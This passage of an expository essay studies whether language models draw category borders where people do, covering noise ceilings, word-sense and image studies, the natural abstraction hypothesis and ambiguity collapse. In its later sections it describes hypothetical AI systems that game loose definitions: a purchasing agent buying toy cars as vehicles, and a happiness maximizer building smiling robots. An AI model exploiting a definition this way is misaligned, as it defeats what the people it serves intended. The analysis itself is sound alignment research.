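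Models' typicality ratings correlate with people's at about .6 or .7, which is low enough to allow errors of this size. Even a model whose typicality ratings matched people's exactly would make some mistakes, because people's ratings left more than a quarter of the variation among contested items unexplained.

### Why contested items are harder to score

If a model's correlation with people is lower for contested items than for a whole list, the model is not necessarily worse at judging them. Correlations shrink when the items are more alike, an effect called range restriction. Suppose that a model's errors are equally large for all items and that its correlation with people over the full list is r. The correlation to expect among a selected group is

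r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of people's rates in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full list. In the eleven-item example, people's rates have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points overall and 14 among the contested five, so u is 0.38. A model with an overall correlation of .95 should then be expected to score only .76 on the contested items. For an overall correlation of .87, the expected figure is .56, so the correlation of −1 in the example is far worse than range restriction could explain.

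The human data are also noisier at the border. When n people answer and a proportion p of the population would say yes, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With a sample of 30 people, the standard error of the proportion who accept an item as a category member is 0.09 if half the population accepts it and 0.03 if 98% do. It would take about 380 people to estimate the rate for the contested item as precisely as 30 people do for the clear one.

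How often a model picks the majority answer is a poor measure of its agreement with people on contested cases. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) tested models of that time on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy fell from about 90% to 50% as agreement among people fell. But when opinion is almost evenly divided, the majority in a sample depends largely on who took part, and no model could predict that reliably.

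### Computing a noise ceiling

To find out how much of a low score comes from noisy human data, researchers can compare people with people. They randomly divide the participants into two halves, calculate each item's yes-rate in each half, and correlate the two sets of rates across items. This correlation, r, is too low for the full sample, which is twice as large. The earlier formula for the reliability of an average (the Spearman–Brown formula), with n = 2, corrects it to 2r/(1 + r). The noise ceiling is the square root of this reliability:

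ceiling = √(2r/(1 + r)).

One random division may give an unusually favorable result by chance, so researchers generally repeat the procedure and average the results. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives a version that averages the corrected values before taking the square root.

If 30 people judged each of the eleven items, the rates from two halves of 15 would correlate at about .57 over the five contested items. The reliability of the full sample would then be .72, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with it would be .85. Over all eleven items, the ceiling would be .99. A model that reproduced the population's exact rates would therefore appear to do worse on the contested items. Ceilings also differ between parts of real datasets. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compared how models and people describe the meanings of words, the reliability of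 the human data was .909 for abstract words and .968 for concrete ones, with about 30 participants per word.

A model can score higher than the agreement between two groups of people, which researchers sometimes use as the highest score a model could get. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared models' rankings of survey questions with rankings based on people's answers. For the ranking that concerned ideology, two random halves of the respondents correlated at .35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at .47. This is possible because the model's predictions contained no sampling noise of their own. Perfect predictions would have reached √.35, or .59.

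But a model's answers may vary between runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) lowers the ceiling to allow for this, using the same product of reliabilities as the earlier correction of ChatGPT's ratings. If the human reliability is .72 and the model's is .80, the highest expected correlation is √(.72 × .80), or .76. Averaging the model's answers over many runs raises the ceiling back towards .85.

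### A test that would answer the question

A good test would begin with new yes-or-no answers about many items in several categories. The researchers would use half of the participants' answers to sort the items into bands by acceptance rate, such as 0–5%, 5–30%, 30–70%, 70–95% and 95–100%, and the other half's answers to score the models. If they used the same answers for both, some items would land in the middle band only because of an unusual sample, and a model that predicted their true rates would seem wrong. Each band should contain about the same number of items so that clear cases don't dominate the results.

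The number of people the researchers need depends on the contested items. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimated that ratings of words would reach a reliability of .90 with about 14 raters per item when the words appeared alone, and 25 to 29 when they appeared in context. Yes-or-no answers about items like D to H would require about 100 people.

The researchers would then ask each model for its own answer and, separately, for its estimate of how many people say yes. They should fix the wording in advance and report both results separately, because the method can change the outcome. In *VAQUUM* (2025), the testing method affected how well models matched people's use of phrases such as *a few* and *many* for images.

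Researchers would compare the correlation in each band with that band's noise ceiling. Because a ceiling doesn't correct for range restriction, they should also report the average difference between the model's rates and people's. This difference needs an allowance for noise too, because even a model that matched the population's rates exactly would differ from the rates in a sample. With 30 people per item, the average difference would be about 7 percentage points for items that half the population accepts and about 2 points for items that 98% accept.

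To separate the threshold from the ordering, the researchers could convert every rate to its position z on the normal curve and fit a straight line:

z(people) = a + b × z(model).

Here a corrects the average threshold and b corrects the spread. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% need a small adjustment first, because their z values are infinite. The model with a threshold of 5.5 gave the tomato 38%, which corresponds to a z of −0.3. With b at 1, an a of 0.5 moves this to 0.2, or 58%, and corrects every other item too. No values of a and b can correct the model that reversed the contested items without making its clear items wrong. Researchers would fit the line on some items and test it on others. If the line removed most of the error, the model would have roughly the human ordering with a different threshold. If large errors remained, the model's criteria would probably differ from people's.

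As in a test for memorized typicality ratings, some items should be new, such as descriptions of invented foods and vehicles. The researchers should also give the test to a separate group of people and score them exactly as they score the models.

Testing whether agreement on clear members predicts agreement on contested ones requires comparing scores on the two kinds of items across many models, because results from a single model can't establish whether the scores are related. With 20 models, the correlation between the two scores would have to reach about .44 to be statistically significant. If all the models classified nearly every clear item correctly, their scores on those items would hardly differ, so the score for clear members should also measure how well a model orders them by typicality.

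Researchers could already try a limited version of this test with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, which *From Tokens to Thoughts* released. But those data come from small groups of Princeton students and may be in recent models' training data.

### Judgments grouped by how much people agree

Some studies outside noun categories have grouped their items by how much people agreed about them. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each with about 32 human judgments of whether someone had behaved acceptably. To reduce the risk of memorization, they had a model reword the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized as coming from the forum. They then asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

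The models came close to the human rates when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, and a panel combining all ten models was off by about 30. The models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

This pattern alone doesn't show that models misunderstand contested dilemmas. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agreed and by 45 points when 55% did. Much of the result could come from the narrow range of models' answers, and an estimate from a belief prompt might be closer to the human figures.

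*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoided this difficulty by checking only whether a model preferred the same course of action as most of ten people. When eight of the ten agreed, large models matched the majority in roughly 80 to 85% of scenarios, and small models often did little better than chance. If the population were evenly divided, ten people would split 8 to 2 or wider only about 11% of the time, so chance majorities are unlikely to explain all of the large models' errors. But the test left out the scenarios that divided people most evenly.

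Models' answers can also vary about as much as people's without varying most on the same cases. In *Conceptual Vagueness in Human and LLM Representations*, Wang, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether articles concerned long-distance or short-distance migration. People agreed only moderately, and the models' answers varied to a similar extent. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which did compare individual cases, found a low correlation between how divided people were and how much a model's answers varied when it imitated different people.

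### Broad and narrow word senses

The most informative comparison of recent language models with people is *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a word in context and asked them to choose its sense from those listed in WordNet. The best models, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the correct sense for about 95% of 4,861 items.

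Three professional lexicographers had independently reviewed a small group of doubtful items, and 307 of these remained in the test. The three models were only 65 to 68% accurate on them. These items made up 6% of the test but accounted for nearly half of GPT-5.5's errors, so its overall score mostly reflected the easier items.

The lexicographers often disagreed too. One sentence described a court ruling that found "no evidence" that passion had driven a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of *evidence*, and one chose the legal sense. Philippov and colleagues therefore scored the answers again after merging closely related senses. The table gives the average agreement between pairs, measured by kappa.

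| Pair | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | .60 | .81 |
| A lexicographer and a model | .55 | .81 |
| Two models | .79 | .93 |

A model agreed with a lexicographer about as well as another lexicographer did when the senses were coarse, but significantly less when they were fine. Merging any senses makes agreement easier, but merging them at random raised the models' accuracy by only 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with 19 to 22 for merging them into the coarse groups. The coarse groups therefore removed many of the distinctions the models had got wrong. These groups came from the researchers' own dictionary project, but the difference between models and lexicographers was also not significant with three public sets of groups.

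The models agreed with one another more than with the lexicographers. In one case, all three models chose the same sense of *negotiation*, which all three lexicographers had rejected. So if several models gave the same answer about a tomato, that would be poor evidence that most people would give it too.

The coarse and fine scores are two ways of scoring the same 307 items, not scores for clear and contested members. Merging two senses removes the border between them, so it doesn't test whether a model that does well on items far from a border also does well on items near it. The researchers also picked the doubtful items because strong models disagreed with the existing labels, and they used GPT-5.5 to help pick them. Three lexicographers are too few to estimate a membership proportion, and choosing from a list of senses is a different task from deciding whether a tomato is a vegetable.

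The study shows that recent models can match experts on broad distinctions and fall short of them on finer ones. The shortfall was a modest .05, and the experts' own agreement was only .60 on the same scale. It's reasonable to expect a similar pattern for noun categories, but we can't infer from this result how large the gap would be or whether a wrong threshold would cause it.

### Images and colours

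Two studies of visual categories allow a comparison across models, and their results suggest opposite answers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that are hard to fool with tiny changes to a picture. The researchers generated 1,008 images that one classifier confidently placed in one category, such as *lion*, and a second classifier placed in another, such as *race car*. Ten people then chose between the two labels for each image.

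The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images had identified 71 to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, but they matched people's answers on these images only 49 to 51% of the time, and did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given answer, but a single classifier with human-like borders could have scored much higher, about 86% in simulations.

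For a fairer test, Reznik and colleagues also used 17 classifiers that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not reliably agree more with people on the new images. But all 17 were among the best of their kind, so their accuracy could have varied too little to reveal a relationship, and the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

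The results for colours look quite different. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed six models 330 standard colour samples, 111 of which were typical examples of their colours.

| Model | Typical colours | All colours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 100% | 78% |
| Molmo | 98% | 82% |
| JanusPro | 98% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94% | 74% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% |
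| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 65% |

Across models, accuracy on the typical colours correlates with accuracy on the full set at .93. The full set includes the 111 typical colours, which inflates the correlation. If each model's accuracy on those 111 were the same under both standards, accuracy on the other 219 would still correlate with accuracy on the typical colours at about .86. A second standard for the full set gives a lower correlation, about .76.

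Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and some may process colours better than others, which would help with every sample. The standards for the full set were computer models of how people name colours, so the study didn't measure how much people disagreed. Still, it is the best available evidence that agreement at the centre of a category can predict agreement further out. The results may differ from those of the image study because Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which classifiers failed, while the colours covered the whole range evenly.

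*Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members* (Rane, Lake and Griffiths, 2026) tested ordinary nouns by asking people and models about the objects in Rosch and Mervis's categories, including whether they belonged to the wrong categories, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. Some models treated "words" as belonging to categories such as vehicles and clothing, and identified several of the vegetables as fruit. A model can therefore accept the right members of a category and also accept things that are plainly outside it. To catch such errors, tests of clear cases need obvious non-members as well as obvious members.

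## What contested cases imply for the claim that models learn human concepts

Some AI safety researchers expect learning systems to learn human concepts without being taught definitions. If they are right, developers could instruct a system in ordinary words such as *tree* or *harm* and expect it to act on what people mean by them. Models' mixed results on contested category members weaken this hope only if borderline cases matter as well as typical ones.

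### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposes that most physical systems have a short summary that captures everything about them that matters far away. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, you only need to know how far the gear has turned. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use in daily life, and many different kinds of learning system will find roughly the same ones. Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test.

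Wentworth's earlier post *Alignment By Default* (2020) applies the idea to AI. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but nothing in it would identify the trees. In neural networks trained to predict data, however, researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of a few, that respond to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because a system with limited memory needs summaries to make predictions, and *tree* is a good one. If such a network also contained a simple representation of human values, rough feedback from people might be enough to make a system act on it.

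Wentworth put the chance that a representation of human values would exist at about 70%, and the chance that training would then make a system use it at 10–20%, for an overall estimate of about 10%. For the second step to work, the feedback would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn to predict the feedback itself. Wentworth later commented that human values are less likely to be natural abstractions than the things people care about, such as trees and other people.

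Language models cannot test the hypothesis cleanly, because they learn from human text. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post pointed out that a system that must predict English captions will learn the categories of English whether or not they are natural. A model that agrees with people about carrots might therefore only have copied a human category. Copying the category could be enough for developers who want the model to follow instructions, but it is not evidence that every learner would find the same one.

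### What the hypothesis predicts about borders

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes categories as clusters in a space with a dimension for every property, where similar things lie close together. Robins and sparrows are near the centre of the bird cluster, and penguins and ostriches are further out. A definition such as "feathered flying things" only has to lead a listener to the right cluster, so he regards the objection that penguins don't fly as nitpicking.

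In *Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth similarly argues that the general properties of dogs define the word *dog*, rather than a boundary between dogs and everything else. On this view, odd cases such as three-legged dogs do not make the concept imprecise. But three-legged dogs are clearly dogs, even if atypical, just as penguins are clearly birds, so they are poor examples of cases where membership is contested.

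In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell stated conditions under which two learners' categories must match. The learners must agree about what new data will look like, and an item's features must be independent once its category is known. Each learner must also be able to identify the category while ignoring any one feature, just as people can recognize a dog by its face, fur or bark.

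This last condition fails for borderline cases. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that an animal is a bird, and each of ten features triples those odds if present and divides them by three if absent. An animal with all ten features has odds of about 59,000 to 1, and ignoring one feature still leaves about 20,000 to 1. An animal with five of the ten has even odds, and ignoring one feature moves the probability to 25% or 75%. Two learners that had noticed slightly different features would agree about the first animal but could easily disagree about the second.

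Wentworth and Lorell tested their conditions by running a clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, of which 0.22 bits remained uncertain given the other run's labels. They consider this a reasonable match. But 0.22 is an average across the flowers, so the runs could still disagree a lot about some of them. For example, the average would also be 0.22 if the runs matched perfectly on 78% of the flowers and, for the remaining 22%, one run's label left two equally likely possibilities for the other's.

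The hypothesis therefore predicts agreement about well-separated clusters but makes few predictions about the items between them. Research on human languages fits the prediction about clusters. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that languages group words with closely related meanings, such as foods or body parts, in similar ways, but differ in how those groups relate to each other.

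In the same comment thread, Wentworth made the stronger claim that natural abstractions are discrete. On this view, two people may have different concepts, but they won't have intuitive notions of snow that differ only slightly. The human data fit this only partly. A cook's and a botanist's ideas of a fruit could be two distinct abstractions, like the groups with different criteria that Verheyen and Storms found. But people's thresholds for category membership differ by small degrees. Wentworth could reply that a threshold isn't part of the concept. Then a model could share the concept of a vegetable and still disagree with most people about the tomato.

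### What happens when a system searches

Contested items may be rare among those people give a system to label, but a system that searches for items can encounter them far more often. Suppose a company tells a purchasing system to buy each employee a vehicle as cheaply as possible, and the system uses GPT-3.5 to decide what counts as a vehicle. The prices below are invented, but the other figures come from Tobia's survey and from Engel and McAdams's test of GPT-3.5.

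| Item | Price | People who call it a vehicle | GPT-3.5 answers that were yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | $40,000 | 97% | 100% |
| Moped | $1,500 | 82% | 100% |
| Bicycle | $300 | 67% | 100% |
| Drone | $60 | 19% | over 85% |
| Toy car | $15 | 30% | over 85% |
| Crutches | $10 | 5% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 agrees with the majority about four of these six items, but the system would still buy toy cars. A model that matched the human percentages and counted an item as a vehicle only if most people did would buy bicycles, which a third of people do not consider vehicles. Even a very accurate model would tend to choose borderline items, because good examples of a vehicle usually cost more than doubtful ones.

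One of GPT-3.5's definitions of a vehicle is any movable object designed to transport people or goods. A system that could also design things might follow that definition and build a thimble-sized cart that carries a grain of rice. The cart is probably not a borderline member, since most people would immediately say it isn't a vehicle. But unlike toy cars, which are familiar, it is very different from the examples from which people and models learned the word, so a model's success with ordinary vehicles is a poor guide to how it would judge the cart.

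Stuart Armstrong's *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (2021) describes how definitions that work well for existing things may fail for other possible things. Almost every featherless biped with flat nails is a human, and people who smile and have high levels of certain hormones are usually happy. But a powerful system that relied on these definitions to make humans happy could build tiny robots with painted smiles and hormones around their processors.

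Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, an article on the website Arbital, suggests that this is the usual result of maximizing a score. For most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome would be a strange extreme, and it might not be an example of the intended thing. A search therefore tends to produce extreme cases when it looks for the highest score, and borderline ones when it looks for the acceptable item that uses the fewest resources.

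Search can also find items that a model badly overrates, even if the model's errors are usually small. In the earlier vegetable example, thresholds averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of people would accept an item with a fit of 3. Suppose a model's estimates of fit have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 1,000 items with a fit of 3, the most overrated would have an estimated fit of about 4.6, and the model would predict that 35% of people would accept it. Among a million such items, the prediction for the most overrated would be 67%, although only about 2% of people would accept it.

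Reznik and colleagues' image experiment is some evidence that this happens in practice. Most of the pictures their classifiers disagreed on were fairly clear to people, so the search mainly found the classifiers' mistakes rather than cases that are hard for everyone.

### Three replies

When people disagree about whether something belongs to a category, there may be no right answer. About half of people call a wheelchair a vehicle, so a system that bought wheelchairs would not clearly have made a mistake. To rely on this argument, researchers would need to show that a model departs from the majority only on items that divide people fairly evenly. GPT-3.5 does not meet that condition, because it usually accepted drones as vehicles and most people do not. The argument does not cover the thimble-sized cart either. Even when neither answer is wrong, the choice can favour one side. For example,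 an insurer would gain from a model that interpreted every contested claim strictly.

A system that can identify contested cases could refer them to its user or leave them undecided. Relying on it would require evidence that its estimates of disagreement follow human disagreement item by item. The spread of models' own answers follows human disagreement poorly. Belief prompts do better, but the most encouraging result for a noun category covers only the word *vehicle*. The system might also have to refer cases to its user very often, since about two-thirds of the items in Hampton's analysis were contested, although everyday requests would probably include a smaller share.

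In extreme cases, the system would need to notice that an item is unlike anything it has learned about. Armstrong suggests defining a category by its actual members and extending it cautiously when features that normally occur together do not. One reader proposed also requiring that anything counted as a happy human originate in humans. Another objected that the form of a tiny smiling face would also depend on what humans are like.

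The remaining reply is that an approximate border is good enough for most purposes. People talk about vegetables every day without settling the tomato's status, and doubtful items were only a small part of Philippov and colleagues' test of word senses. Supporting this reply requires measuring how often a system encounters contested items in actual use and how serious its mistakes are. Figures from ordinary text are not adequate for a system that searches, because the search determines which items it encounters.

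### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. They apply the term both to words with several meanings and to words with one meaning but a fuzzy boundary.

In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a 2023 law against books that depict "sex acts". The Bible has passages that might qualify. A plain yes or no would hide both that the case is borderline and the reasons for deciding either way.

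Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss the ground-level trampoline in James Snell's insurance dispute. Critics of Judge Newsom's experiment have mostly asked whether chatbots can reliably report a word's ordinary meaning, but they question whether *landscaping* has one correct meaning to report. It could mean improving the look of land, maintaining plants or changing an environment more generally. A judge would normally compare these meanings and publish reasons for choosing one, and the losing side could appeal.

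Another example is the written principles that some developers use to train models to correct their own answers. In an earlier study, He and colleagues had several models apply such principles to the same scenarios, and the models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of them. The researchers proposed making the verdicts consistent by refining the principles or restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think consistent verdicts could be worse, because they would hide a question on which reasonable people differ. That could easily happen, since the models in the word-sense test agreed with one another more than with the lexicographers.

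People and institutions also settle open questions all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because they do it on a huge scale, in confident prose that users often treat as final, and usually without a named decision-maker or a right of appeal. They list nine risks, including that users lose the habit of thinking through such questions and that a single interpretation becomes standard everywhere. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how common any of these harms are. They accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

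They propose remedies at four points:

- **Training:** developers could reward models for listing the possible interpretations or asking which one the user means.
- **Deployment:** an organization could run several paraphrases of its policy and send a case to human staff when the verdicts differ. It could also have the model compare new cases with past decisions, as judges do.
- **Interface:** a chatbot could show several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each.
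- **Vague requests:** a system could point out the details it has filled in, such as the age of a woman in a generated picture.

The paraphrasing method would need careful testing. With the nine wordings that Purushothama and colleagues used, staff would have had to review almost every insurance claim. Sending claims to staff is useful if people disagree about those claims, but a model's verdict can also change because of the wording alone.

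### Concepts that models cannot convey

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 1,270 concepts used to judge writing in eight fields, including humour, news and peer review. They found no match between the concepts that models can easily pass to one another and those on which people agree. We might expect a match if models and people found the same concepts natural.

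In their test, one model labels texts according to a written instruction, such as "identify jokes that end with a surprise". A second model receives the labelled texts without the instruction and tries to reconstruct it. The first model then applies the reconstructed instruction to new texts. If the new labels match those from the original instruction, the labelled texts have conveyed the concept to the second model.

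Spangher and colleagues repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models of different sizes and projected how the results would change as models became more capable. By their standard, models could already convey 321 concepts and were still improving on another 884. Models seemed to have reached a limit below the standard on the other 65. Many of these concepts concerned identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. Even GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the original 14 models, did not meet the standard on any of the 65.

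They then looked for published studies of how well people agree when they apply the same concepts.

| Concepts | Number | Number with human studies | People agree moderately or well | People agree poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models seem unable to convey | 65 | 37 | 76% | 24% |
| Models can convey, or are improving | 1,205 | 679 | 47% | 53% |

Models may easily convey a concept to each other even when people disagree about it. Trained readers agreed fairly well about whom a dark-humour meme targets (kappa of .72), but models could not convey that concept. People agreed little about how much a joke makes them laugh (.12 on a similar scale), yet this was among the concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying.

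The comparison is rough because a language model helped find and match the human studies, the studies used different methods, and 28 of the 65 concepts had no matching study. The test uses no human labels, so two models can do well by sharing a simple but wrong rule. A model may also have a concept that it fails to convey. Spangher and colleagues added labelled examples to the instructions, in case models could illustrate concepts they could not explain, but this barely helped.

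### From vegetables to harm

Developers are more concerned about words such as *harm* than words such as *vegetable*. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *harmful* is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even when it clearly means emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular insult is bad enough to count. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness resembles the one between criteria and thresholds in research on everyday categories, so researchers could use the same methods to find out whether a model and people disagree about the criteria or the threshold.

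The results are harder to extend to contested concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post argued that *tree* is more likely to be a natural abstraction than *justice*, because ideas of justice depend on human instincts and history as well as on the things they describe. Ideas of *harm* probably do too. People also have stronger reasons to dispute what counts as harm than how to classify a tomato, since the answer can decide whether a post stays online or who has to pay compensation. Close agreement between a model and people about tomatoes would therefore not show that the model draws the border of *harm* where people do.

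Poor agreement about vehicles does not settle whether models share the human concept of *harm* either, because developers put far more effort into teaching models what is harmful than what is a vehicle. However, in Russo and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, which is more direct evidence, models came close to people's verdicts only on clear cases, not contested ones. That study asked whether someone had behaved acceptably, which is closer to asking about harm than any question about vegetables is, but is still a different question.
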